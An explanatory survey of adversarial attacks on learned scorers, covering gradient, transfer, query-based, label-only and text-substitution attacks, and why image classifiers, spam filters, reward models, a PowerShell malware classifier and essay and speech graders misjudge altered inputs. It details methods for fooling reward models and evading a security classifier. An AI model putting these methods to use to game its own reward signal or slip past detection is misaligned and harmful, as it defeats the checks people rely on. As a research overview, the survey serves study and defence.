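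PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how consistent its results were by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in many different places, often far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find much worse inputs than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated worse inputs may exist. Using more steps and starts did strengthen the attack somewhat. Against a digit classifier that they had trained to resist attack, PGD with 40 steps and one start left accuracy at 93.2%, while 100 steps and 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open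 Foundation Models* (2025).

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of doing the most damage within a fixed budget, their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ in the valid range, where

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

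The values Z are the logits, the raw class scores that the network later converts into probabilities. The first part of f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, so f falls as this gap shrinks. The constant κ sets how far t's logit must exceed the others. With κ = 0 the attack stops when t's logit equals the highest of the others, and a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The weight c balances the size of the change against success, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that works.

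Much of the improvement came from the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions, and the best needed changes about three times smaller than the worst, which was the usual training loss. When a network assigns very high confidence to the right answer, the loss for the target label hardly responds to small changes in the image. Its gradient was about a million times smaller at the original image than at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the attack no longer keeps the change small. Logits change at a much steadier rate between the two images.

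The search also had to keep each pixel between 0 and 1, and clipping pixels to that range can leave the search stuck. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searching over w without limits.

They compared methods on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, choosing the target labels at random. The fast gradient sign method produced the chosen label for 2% of images, an iterative version of it for 99%, and their attack for 100%. Their changes were 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier methods when measured by the overall change or by the number of altered pixels. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

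Using logits also exposed another case of false robustness. A training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits so large that the computer rounded the gradients of the probabilities to zero, so most existing attacks had no gradient to follow. Their own attack succeeded on every image they tried. As with the PDF detectors, the misjudged inputs had existed before the attack found them.

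### Preparing the attack on another model

An attacker without access to the target's parameters cannot compute its gradient. One way around this is to compute the gradient of a surrogate model and rely on the resulting attack transferring to the target.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the attacker needs neither the target's training data nor a large labelled dataset. They began with a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, used the target to label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels. Then they made a new input from each old one by shifting it in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, labelled the new inputs with the target, and trained again. The set doubles in each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six. The aim is to learn the target's decision boundaries, which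 takes far fewer queries than copying everything it does. Inputs made by adding random noise did not work, probably because they looked too little like real data.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models they had trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google, without access to the models' internals. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the inputs prepared on the surrogate, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The number, size and type of layers in the surrogate made relatively little difference. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer between models of the same type and of different types, so an attacker doesn't need to know the target's type.

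Transfer is less dependable than these figures suggest. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out that it often fails when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. It can also fail when the two models were trained differently. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small colour photographs to resist attack, and it was 87.3% accurate on clean images. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% using the classifier's own gradients, and to 64.2% using those of a separately trained copy. When the surrogate had the same design but ordinary training, accuracy fell only to 86.0%.

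### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a numerical score with each verdict, the attacker can measure its gradient directly instead of using another model's. In the linear example, adding one "meeting" lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.2, so the word's weight is −0.5. The same method works on images, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, and measuring each separately would take hundreds of thousands of queries for a single step.

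Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once, at random. They draw a random direction u, query the target at x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and note how much the probability P of the wanted label differs. The estimate of the gradient is

(1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

The attacker averages n directions, counting those that raise the probability as positive and those that lower it as negative. The average points roughly toward higher probability, and the attacker uses it as the gradient estimate in PGD. The estimate is noisy, but each step needs only a modest number of queries.

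Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on an ImageNet classifier, with randomly chosen target labels and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel. They also tested attackers who had less information. The table gives their results, with a cost based on the $2.40 per 1,000 queries they quote for one commercial image classifier.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at that price |
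|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,480 |

If a classifier returns only the top label's probability, an attacker who starts from the original image gets no score for the label they want. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the wanted class and gradually blend in the original while keeping the wanted label on top. They used this approach in the first targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only a few labels.

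Judging by the figures, hiding scores appears to greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs without preventing it. The number in the last row is high partly because Ilyas and colleagues had to create a substitute for the missing score. They did this by repeatedly adding random noise to the image and counting how often it kept the wanted label, and each count required more queries.

### Searching with labels alone

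When an input is far from the boundary, a verdict without a score gives the attacker almost no information. In the worked example, adding one word of either kind to the original message leaves it blocked. If the spammer has already added three "meeting"s, the score is 0.2. One more "meeting" then gets the message through, while one "regards" brings the score to exactly 0 and leaves it blocked. Because the message was close to the boundary, the spammer can learn from these two verdicts which word lowers the score more.

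*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which searches along the boundary between inputs the target judges correctly and inputs it misjudges. The attack starts with an input that the target already misjudges, however different it is from the original. For an untargeted attack on an image classifier, random noise is enough. The attack then proposes a small random sideways move combined with a slight move towards the original. It keeps the change if the target still misjudges the result and discards it otherwise. Over many steps, the input moves along the boundary towards the original. The method adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways moves succeed, which indicates that the boundary is nearly straight at that scale.

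Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's final changes were about as small as those of attacks with full access to the model. On one ImageNet model, the median squared change per pixel value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, a method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The Boundary Attack can also use any yes-or-no criterion for success, such as whether an essay grader's mark reaches 5. It never uses a gradient, so flat gradients don't hinder it.

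Its weakness is the number of queries, many of which go on moves that it then discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made use of the failures. At a point x on the boundary, their method tries B random directions uᵢ and records φ = +1 if the target misjudges x + δuᵢ, for a small step δ, and φ = −1 if it does not. The average

(1/B) Σᵢ φ(x + δuᵢ) uᵢ

points approximately along the gradient, and Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction becomes exact as δ shrinks to zero. The attack steps that way, into the misjudged region, then searches along the line back to the original input until it meets the boundary again. In their experiments this took significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

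Finding the boundary also takes queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these queries by comparing two directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in either. If a change of a certain size misleads the target in one direction but not in the other, the first direction is better, and the attack can continue from it.

The number of queries an attack needs matters because services can limit queries. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours, and 11,550 would take less than seven minutes. Chen and colleagues add that a service's owner could treat many nearly identical queries as fraud. Many learned scorers have stricter limits. For example, a student may be able to submit an essay to a grader only once.

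### When the input is text

Even image attacks have to deal with discrete inputs. A stored pixel takes one of 256 values, and the ideal value for an attack may fall between two of them. Carlini and Wagner rounded each pixel to the nearest whole value. When the rounding spoiled an attack, they were always able to repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

Rounding works much less well for words. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient of the score with respect to those numbers, but moving an embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the score gives a point that corresponds to no word. The nearest real word may be far away and affect the score differently.

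The attacker also has to preserve the text's meaning, and counting altered words does not measure this. Inserting the single word "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word. Hummel and colleagues note that a test of robustness on text must therefore consider meaning and fluency as well as changed labels.

Word substitution is a common way to meet this requirement. The attacker lists acceptable replacements for each word, usually synonyms, and looks for a combination that changes the verdict. A 20-word message with ten synonyms for each word has 11²⁰ possible versions, or nearly 7 × 10²⁰.

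Greedy search makes the problem manageable. The attacker tries every one-word replacement, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats with the words that remain. For the 20-word message, this takes at most 2,100 queries. Many attackers use fewer queries by first deleting each word in turn to see which ones affect the score, then trying synonyms only for those. The method needs no gradients, so it works on any target that returns a score.

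Greedy search can miss a pair of replacements that work only together, but checking all pairs soon takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that an early image attack that searched for pairs of pixels would need about 2³⁶ operations per step on an ImageNet photograph.

With white-box access, gradients can narrow the search. HotFlip, which Hummel and colleagues cite as an early example, uses them to choose changes to characters and words. If a word has embedding e and a candidate replacement has embedding e′, the replacement changes g by approximately

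(e′ − e) · ∇g,

where ∇g is the gradient with respect to the embedding of the original word. Take embeddings of just two numbers, with "free" at (1.0, 0.5) and a gradient of (0.6, −0.2). Replacing "free" with "complimentary" at (0.2, 0.7) should change the score by −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.52. Replacing it with "gratis" at (0.9, 1.0) should change it by only −0.16. One gradient calculation thus ranks every word in the vocabulary at once. Because words lie far apart, the estimates can be badly wrong, so a careful attacker uses them only to make a shortlist and then runs the scorer on each candidate.

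An attacker who doesn't need to preserve any content can search over all tokens instead of only synonyms. The result may be gibberish that scores well, which has been a problem for reward models in particular.

Small edits may do very little if the attacker does not search for ones that work. Hummel and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a compact language model they had trained to detect spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They made a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, replacing some letters with digits, adding spaces and appending a polite phrase, and deliberately did not optimise these edits against the model. The spam probability mostly changed only a little, and none of the messages got past the filter. This shows that the filter tolerates some ordinary irregularities in text, but not that it would withstand an attacker who searches.

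In the PDF experiment, the attacker could easily turn a list of keyword counts back into a working file, but Biggio and colleagues warn that this is not always possible. If a detector counts overlapping sequences of characters, for example, changing one sequence also changes its neighbours, and there may be no real file with the counts the attack requires. They suggest altering the real object at each step to follow the gradient as closely as possible.

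### One change for many inputs

The methods so far start afresh with every input. To find a universal perturbation v, which works on most inputs, an attacker can minimise an average,

(1/n) Σᵢ g(xᵢ + v), with v within the budget,

over a sample of n inputs, in the hope that v will also work on inputs outside the sample.

Against a linear scorer, every attack is universal in this sense. If the scorer doesn't cap the word count, adding "meeting" four times lowers the score by 2 whatever else the message contains, which gets any message with a score below 2 past the filter. This is why a spammer could reuse one list of innocent words for every advertisement. In a neural network, the best direction differs from input to input, so it is much less obvious that a single change would work on most inputs. Han and Rubinstein credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with a method, based on DeepFool, that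 computes universal perturbations for image networks.

For text, v is usually a phrase that the attacker appends to the input. A greedy search can build it one word at a time, each time choosing the word that most improves the average score over the sample. Later sections describe such phrases that mislead language-model judges.

Searching for a universal perturbation may take many queries, but the attacker can run the search once, on a surrogate if necessary, and reuse the result without querying the target again. This makes it the most practical option against a scorer that accepts only one submission per person. People with no technical knowledge can also carry out the attack by pasting in the phrase that the search found.

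## Why do learned scorers misjudge these inputs?

A model can do well on ordinary inputs and still misjudge many others. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, mostly for image classifiers: training data leave gaps, many small effects add up, models use predictive patterns that people don't, and high-dimensional geometry makes some errors unavoidable. Some of these can be true together.

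### Gaps in the training data

Training fits a scorer to its training examples and only indirectly affects its output on inputs unlike any of them. Suppose a developer trains a linear spam filter step by step from random starting weights. Each step changes a word's weight in proportion to how often the word occurs in the examples. If "heliotrope" occurs in none of them, its weight stays at its random starting value. A spammer who discovers that this value is strongly negative can add the word to messages to get them past the filter.

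In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a neural network trained on handwritten digits 10,000 images of random noise, which were very far from its training data. For 98.35% of them, the network gave some digit a probability above 50%, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 92.8%. It labelled 45.3% of them as 5s and none as 8s. A radial basis function network, which responds only near stored points, made no such mistakes. The researchers then trained a network to reject random noise, but a single gradient step applied to the noise could still mislead it.

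Adversarial examples usually lie much closer to real inputs than noise does. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin suggested that real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the sheet and can lie close to it. A small step off the sheet may then cross the boundary. In a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier for d-dimensional inputs, but a classifier that is also robust to small changes needs on the order of √d examples. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes this as a lot more data, but still a limited amount.

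Separately trained models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that a scorer's values away from the data are not simply arbitrary. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misjudged an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging several models should cancel arbitrary errors, but an ensemble of twelve networks with different random starts still misclassified 91.1% of the images that Goodfellow and colleagues altered to mislead it. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that adversarial examples form dense regions, contrary to an earlier explanation that they were isolated pockets scattered like the rational numbers among the reals.

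### Many small effects

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most models respond almost linearly to their inputs, so changes too small to notice add up. Suppose a linear scorer has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each input by 0.02. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.0. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.03.

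If a scorer has n inputs and an average weight size of m, a change of ε to each input that is aligned with the weights moves the score by εmn. A random change of the same size typically moves it by about εm√n when the weights are similar in size. The aligned change is therefore about √n times as effective, or more than 500 times for an image of 268,203 numbers. A scorer can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an ImageNet network's label by altering each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

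The linear explanation shows why one-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method work. It also explains why training on noisy images gives little protection, since random noise rarely lines up with the weights. A digit classifier trained with random noise added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for one trained without it. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, which would explain why an attack built for one model can fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed developers' preference for nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

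However, the calculation assumes that the average weight stays the same as the number of inputs grows. If a developer replaces every pixel with a block of four identical pixels, a linear scorer can give the same scores with weights a quarter of the size. An aligned change of 0.02 per pixel then moves the score no further than before. Adding inputs makes a linear scorer easier to attack only if the total size of the weights also grows.

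*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly. Many neural networks divide their input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the experiments, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because the slope may change only slightly at each boundary, in which case small effects would still add up along the path. But the result does mean that the linear explanation is at best an approximation.

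### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many misleading changes exploit real information about the classes. (The first author also led the 2018 work on attacks with limited queries.) They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry the animal in a photograph looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

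the average of y · f(x) is positive.

A feature is useful if its average correlation with the correct label is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A faint texture found mostly in photographs of cats would be useful but not robust, since an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it treats this texture the same as whiskers or ears.

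The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, the researchers picked a class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that class's label. The results look mislabelled to a person, since a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The faint changes must therefore have carried information about what real cats look like.

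In a harder version, the new label depended on the true class, so every altered dog image was labeled "frog", for example. A classifier that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs frogs and do worse than chance, but the new classifier got 43.7% right. On a second dataset, made by grouping ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, accuracy was 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the harder one.

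Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier used. They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. It was 85.4% accurate on normal photographs and 48.2% under a small attack that reduced a standard classifier to 4.5%. Because both classifiers were trained in the ordinary way, much of the vulnerability came from the data.

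The results also suggest why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harder mislabelled set, and the designs that learned most from it were also misled most often by attacks prepared on the original classifier.

Other researchers have found limits to this explanation. Goh showed that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set, which may account for a small part of the 63.3%. This objection is weaker against the harder version, in which visible information points to the wrong class. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features may not be the only cause. It's also unclear how alien the features are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment where people chose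 the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most images. People may perceive some of these patterns without normally relying on them.

### High-dimensional geometry

Better data or training might remove the causes described so far. But for some kinds of data, no classifier can avoid the problem, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018).

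If you paint a hemisphere of a globe with a radius of 1, and every point within a distance of 0.1 of that hemisphere, the paint covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, painting half of the surface and every point within 0.1 of it covers at least 99.6%, whatever the shape of that half.

Now let the painted half be the inputs that a classifier does not assign to some class. Almost every input that it does assign to the class must then lie within 0.1 of one that it labels differently. Shafahi and colleagues consider any class whose label covers at most half of a sphere in n dimensions. They show that a random member of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

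1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2).

Here V is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the sphere. A similar result holds for a cube, which is a better model of images because every pixel has a minimum and a maximum value.

With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the guarantee disappears once V reaches about 236. V is far higher for real images because they are concentrated in a small part of the space, and almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the available space real classes of images occupy. It finds that the share shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises, which makes the guarantee for the cube empty.

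The same researchers nevertheless found that classifiers of larger images are easier to mislead. They trained 192 networks on three image datasets, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and measured the average squared change per pixel needed to mislead a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the change needed to mislead the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food. It fell by a factor of more than 20 when the task was to identify which AI image generator had made a picture. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry and data or the design of the networks.

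Shafahi and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of pixels is not the real cause. They proved that enlarging digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones does not change the theoretical limit relative to image size. Ordinary classifiers still became easier to mislead, which the researchers attributed to weak training. When they compared enlarged digits (3,136 inputs) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 inputs), the photograph classifier was much more vulnerable, perhaps because photographs vary in more complicated ways.

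*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses standard image datasets to estimate how robust an imperfect classifier could be, given how closely the data cluster. In most settings, the best existing models fell far short of that limit, so geometry cannot be the only problem. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* points out that people seem to classify images robustly with few errors, which also counts against the idea that vulnerability is inevitable. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the theorems as a warning about geometry and not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

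### Which explanations are compatible?

The linear and feature explanations are compatible. A pattern spread across thousands of pixels, each weakly correlated with the label, is both a sum of small effects and a non-robust feature. The linear explanation describes how the effects add up, and the feature explanation describes why the weights have the values they do. The spam filters of 2004 are a simple example of both, since the word "meeting" is more common in legitimate mail and a spammer can easily add it.

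The data-gap and feature explanations predict different results in the mislabelled-photograph experiment. If the faint changes had exploited only arbitrary errors, the new classifier would have done no better than guessing. Its 63.3% accuracy shows that many of the changes carried real information, but Nakkiran's examples show that some changes do not. Both kinds of weakness probably exist, in proportions that depend on the scorer and the method of attack.

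The geometric explanation should apply even to an untrained model. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this kind of argument to image networks with random weights, where learned features cannot be the cause. But geometry alone does not explain why two classifiers of the same photographs can differ so much in accuracy under attack. In one comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got none of the attacked photographs right, while one trained to resist attacks got 70.9% right.

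The cause of a misjudgment affects whether retraining will fix it. Suppose a developer discovers that a phrase raises an essay grader's marks, and retrains the grader on the same essays from a new random start. The phrase will probably stop working if it exploited an arbitrary value in the grader, but will probably still work if it exploited a pattern in the teachers' marks. In the second case, collecting more essays of the same kind may only reinforce the pattern.

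### What preference data leave open

Reward models have an additional problem, because preference data record which answer a person chose but not why. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

r = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length,

and in every training pair the preferred answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward, which is w₁ + w₂ for every pair. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore fit the data equally well, and each gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning. An attacker who adds three units of padding gains nothing under the first set of weights, three points under the second and six under the third.

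Real data are less uniform, and some preferred answers are short. But headings, lists and a confident tone may also correlate with quality. To separate these features from quality, developers need enough pairs in which the better answer lacks them.

Length is also visible to anyone, unlike the faint patterns in photographs. The model errs by treating it as evidence of quality when a careful reader would not. Attackers on text scorers often don't need to hide their changes, so shortcuts like this may matter more to them than the combined effect of many imperceptible changes.

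*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea of predictive but fragile features to reward models. In one example, a model preferred the correct date for the signing of the US Declaration of Independence. Its preference reversed when the researchers added a warning that the correct answer might be misleading and an assurance that the wrong answer was helpful and safe. This test gives the attacker more access than usual, since someone competing against another answer can normally edit only their own. Even a false warning is also arguably evidence about an answer's quality.

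The researchers also had GPT-4o paraphrase both answers, focusing on the words with the largest gradients, until the preference reversed. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish the original pairs from the successfully altered ones. For one reward model, the classifier's accuracy on paraphrased pairs was 50.9% using the raw internal activity and 94.6% using the sparse features. The alterations leave a detectable trace, although the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

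Using these features to change the model's output is a better test of whether they matter. A learned correction restored the right preference in 81.3% of pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of paraphrased pairs, and it worked better on added phrases for every model and dataset tested. A stock phrase may act through a compact pattern that one correction can counter, while a paraphrase may combine many smaller effects, as the linear explanation would suggest.

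*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and changing one slightly alters the apparent strength of others. If this explanation is right, an attacker could create a false reading of an important feature by changing several unrelated ones. Those unrelated features would not need to predict the label, contrary to the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

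### Inside a classifier of malicious scripts

When a malicious program gets past a classifier, the model may have missed the evidence, or it may have detected the evidence and then misused it. Fetterman (2026) investigated this in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* using scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating Windows. The study compared a general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture and further training on security material. On one set of matched scripts, the security model was 100% accurate and the general model 95.3%.

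Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did. One rewrite replaced the command Invoke-WebRequest, which downloads a file, with its standard abbreviation, iwr. Others assembled a command's name from pieces or alternated capital and small letters. The security model missed 19 of 153 rewritten scripts, including all four that used iwr, while the general model missed none.

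To find where the security model held evidence of malicious content, Fetterman swapped parts of its internal activity between matched malicious and harmless scripts. Swapping the output of four attention heads (components that gather information from elsewhere in the text) in layer 12 removed about 81% of the model's average margin in favour of "malicious". When the model missed a script that used iwr, these heads still responded to the malicious content, but the feed-forward blocks reversed the effect of that response before layer 13, so that it counted towards "harmless".

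This fits the feature explanation well. Further training appears to have taught the model to associate certain full command names with malice, which improved its accuracy on ordinary scripts but also made it sensitive to how those names are spelled. Geometry and architecture don't explain the difference well, because both models process the same scripts and have the same design.

However, when Fetterman neutralised the name Invoke-WebRequest inside the security model, the model rated scripts containing that command as more suspicious on average, whereas the general model rated them as less suspicious after the same change. The name had therefore been making the security model less likely to return a malicious verdict, so the loss of a suspicious word cannot fully explain the misses. Fetterman suggests that the abbreviation also disrupts how the model uses the surrounding text, such as web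 addresses and command arguments.

An instruction to judge each script by its overall purpose fixed the misses caused by iwr but raised misses from 5 to 12 on a set of 43 scripts with altered capitalisation. The groups that failed consistently contained only four scripts each, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common it is. A simpler explanation for the general model's perfect record may be its larger average margin in favour of "malicious", which was 8.15, compared with 3.75 for the security model. A disturbance of the same size would therefore be less likely to change its verdict.

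## How have essay graders, translation metrics and image-quality scorers fared?

Researchers were attacking essay graders before the spam experiments of 2004. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes a 2001 study of e-rater, an automatic grader from Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company that runs the GRE exam for graduate-school applicants. In that study, Powers and colleagues asked experts in writing and language technology to write essays that e-rater would mark too high or too low, and had human graders mark the same essays. The experts found it easier to get a mark that was too high, which they could do just by repeating the same paragraphs many times.

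E-rater measures features of an essay, such as its grammatical errors and the rarity of its words, and combines them in a linear formula to predict a mark. An attacker can therefore exploit it much as they would a linear spam filter.

### Essays

In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three students wrote BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes an essay containing the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." E-rater gave that essay 6 out of 6.

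Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All of them scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman had made each long essay by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones. No human graders marked the essays, but it seems very unlikely that one would have given them a 6.

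Cahill and colleagues at ETS then repeated the test on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower marks, but still far higher than the essays deserved. The BABEL essays' vocabulary sophistication values did not overlap with those of real essays. A linear formula cannot treat an extreme value as suspicious, so the rare words raised the essays' marks.

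Perelman and ETS disagree about how much this matters. Cahill and colleagues trained a detector that perfectly separated BABEL essays from real ones on their test set, and they point out that in high-stakes exams a human rater reviews essays that e-rater marks far too high. Perelman replies that students couldn't run BABEL during an exam, but they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. There is weaker evidence that this milder strategy works. In an experiment by Bejar and colleagues, replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80–90% of e-rater's marks unchanged.

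Neural graders had similar problems. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested four of them and EASE, an older grader that uses hand-designed features. The researchers altered 2,600 school essays by up to 25%, for example by adding song lyrics or false statements, deleting the ending, or shuffling the sentences. EASE gave 82% of the altered essays a higher mark than the originals, though usually not much higher. The most reliable neural grader gave higher marks to only 7%.

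A grader based on BERT, an early language model, gave BABEL essays average marks between 87% and 97% of the way up the scale on all eight essay questions. Its designers had used shuffled and off-topic essays in developing it, but this preparation did not carry over to a new kind of nonsense. Another neural grader, SkipFlow, placed the BABEL essays only 20–40% of the way up.

Unlike most such studies, this one also asked people to judge the altered essays. In a survey of 200 people covering eight types of alteration, 69% to 92% of participants marked the altered essay lower, and the average drop was about 30%. Some participants saw the original's mark first, which may have influenced their answers, but most of the changes almost certainly made the essays worse. A follow-up, *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), concluded that such graders treat an essay as a bag of words,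 which would explain why shuffling the sentences often had so little effect on their scores.

### Speech

None of these alterations came from a search against the grader. Raina, Gales and Knill (2020) ran such a search in *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems*, looking for a single phrase that would raise any candidate's mark in a business English test. Candidates talk for up to a minute on a set topic, software transcribes the answer, and a neural network marks the transcript from 0 to 6.

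A surrogate model first narrows the vocabulary to the 100 most promising words, and the attack then builds its phrase from them by greedy search. Finding a six-word phrase with a sample of 200 speakers takes about 120,000 queries to the real grader, far more than an exam candidate could make.

On 202 other speakers, adding a six-word phrase to the end of each answer raised the average mark from 3.49 to 4.33. A 20-word phrase raised it to about 5.7, while random phrases had no such effect. With the six-word phrase, the share of marks within half a grade of a human expert's fell from 59.9% to 27.2%. The experts had marked only the original answers, so this comparison assumes that six stray words do not improve an answer of about 79 words, which seems safe. It is less certain that the phrase would be transcribed correctly if spoken. The researchers added it directly to the transcripts, and the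 transcription software got about one word in five wrong on this test.

The same phrase raised the marks of an older grader with hand-designed features by only 0.14. A phrase built specifically for that grader raised them by 0.39, so some of its apparent resistance was just poor transfer. (Raina and Gales later used the same idea against language-model judges, which a later section covers.)

### Graders in 2025 and 2026

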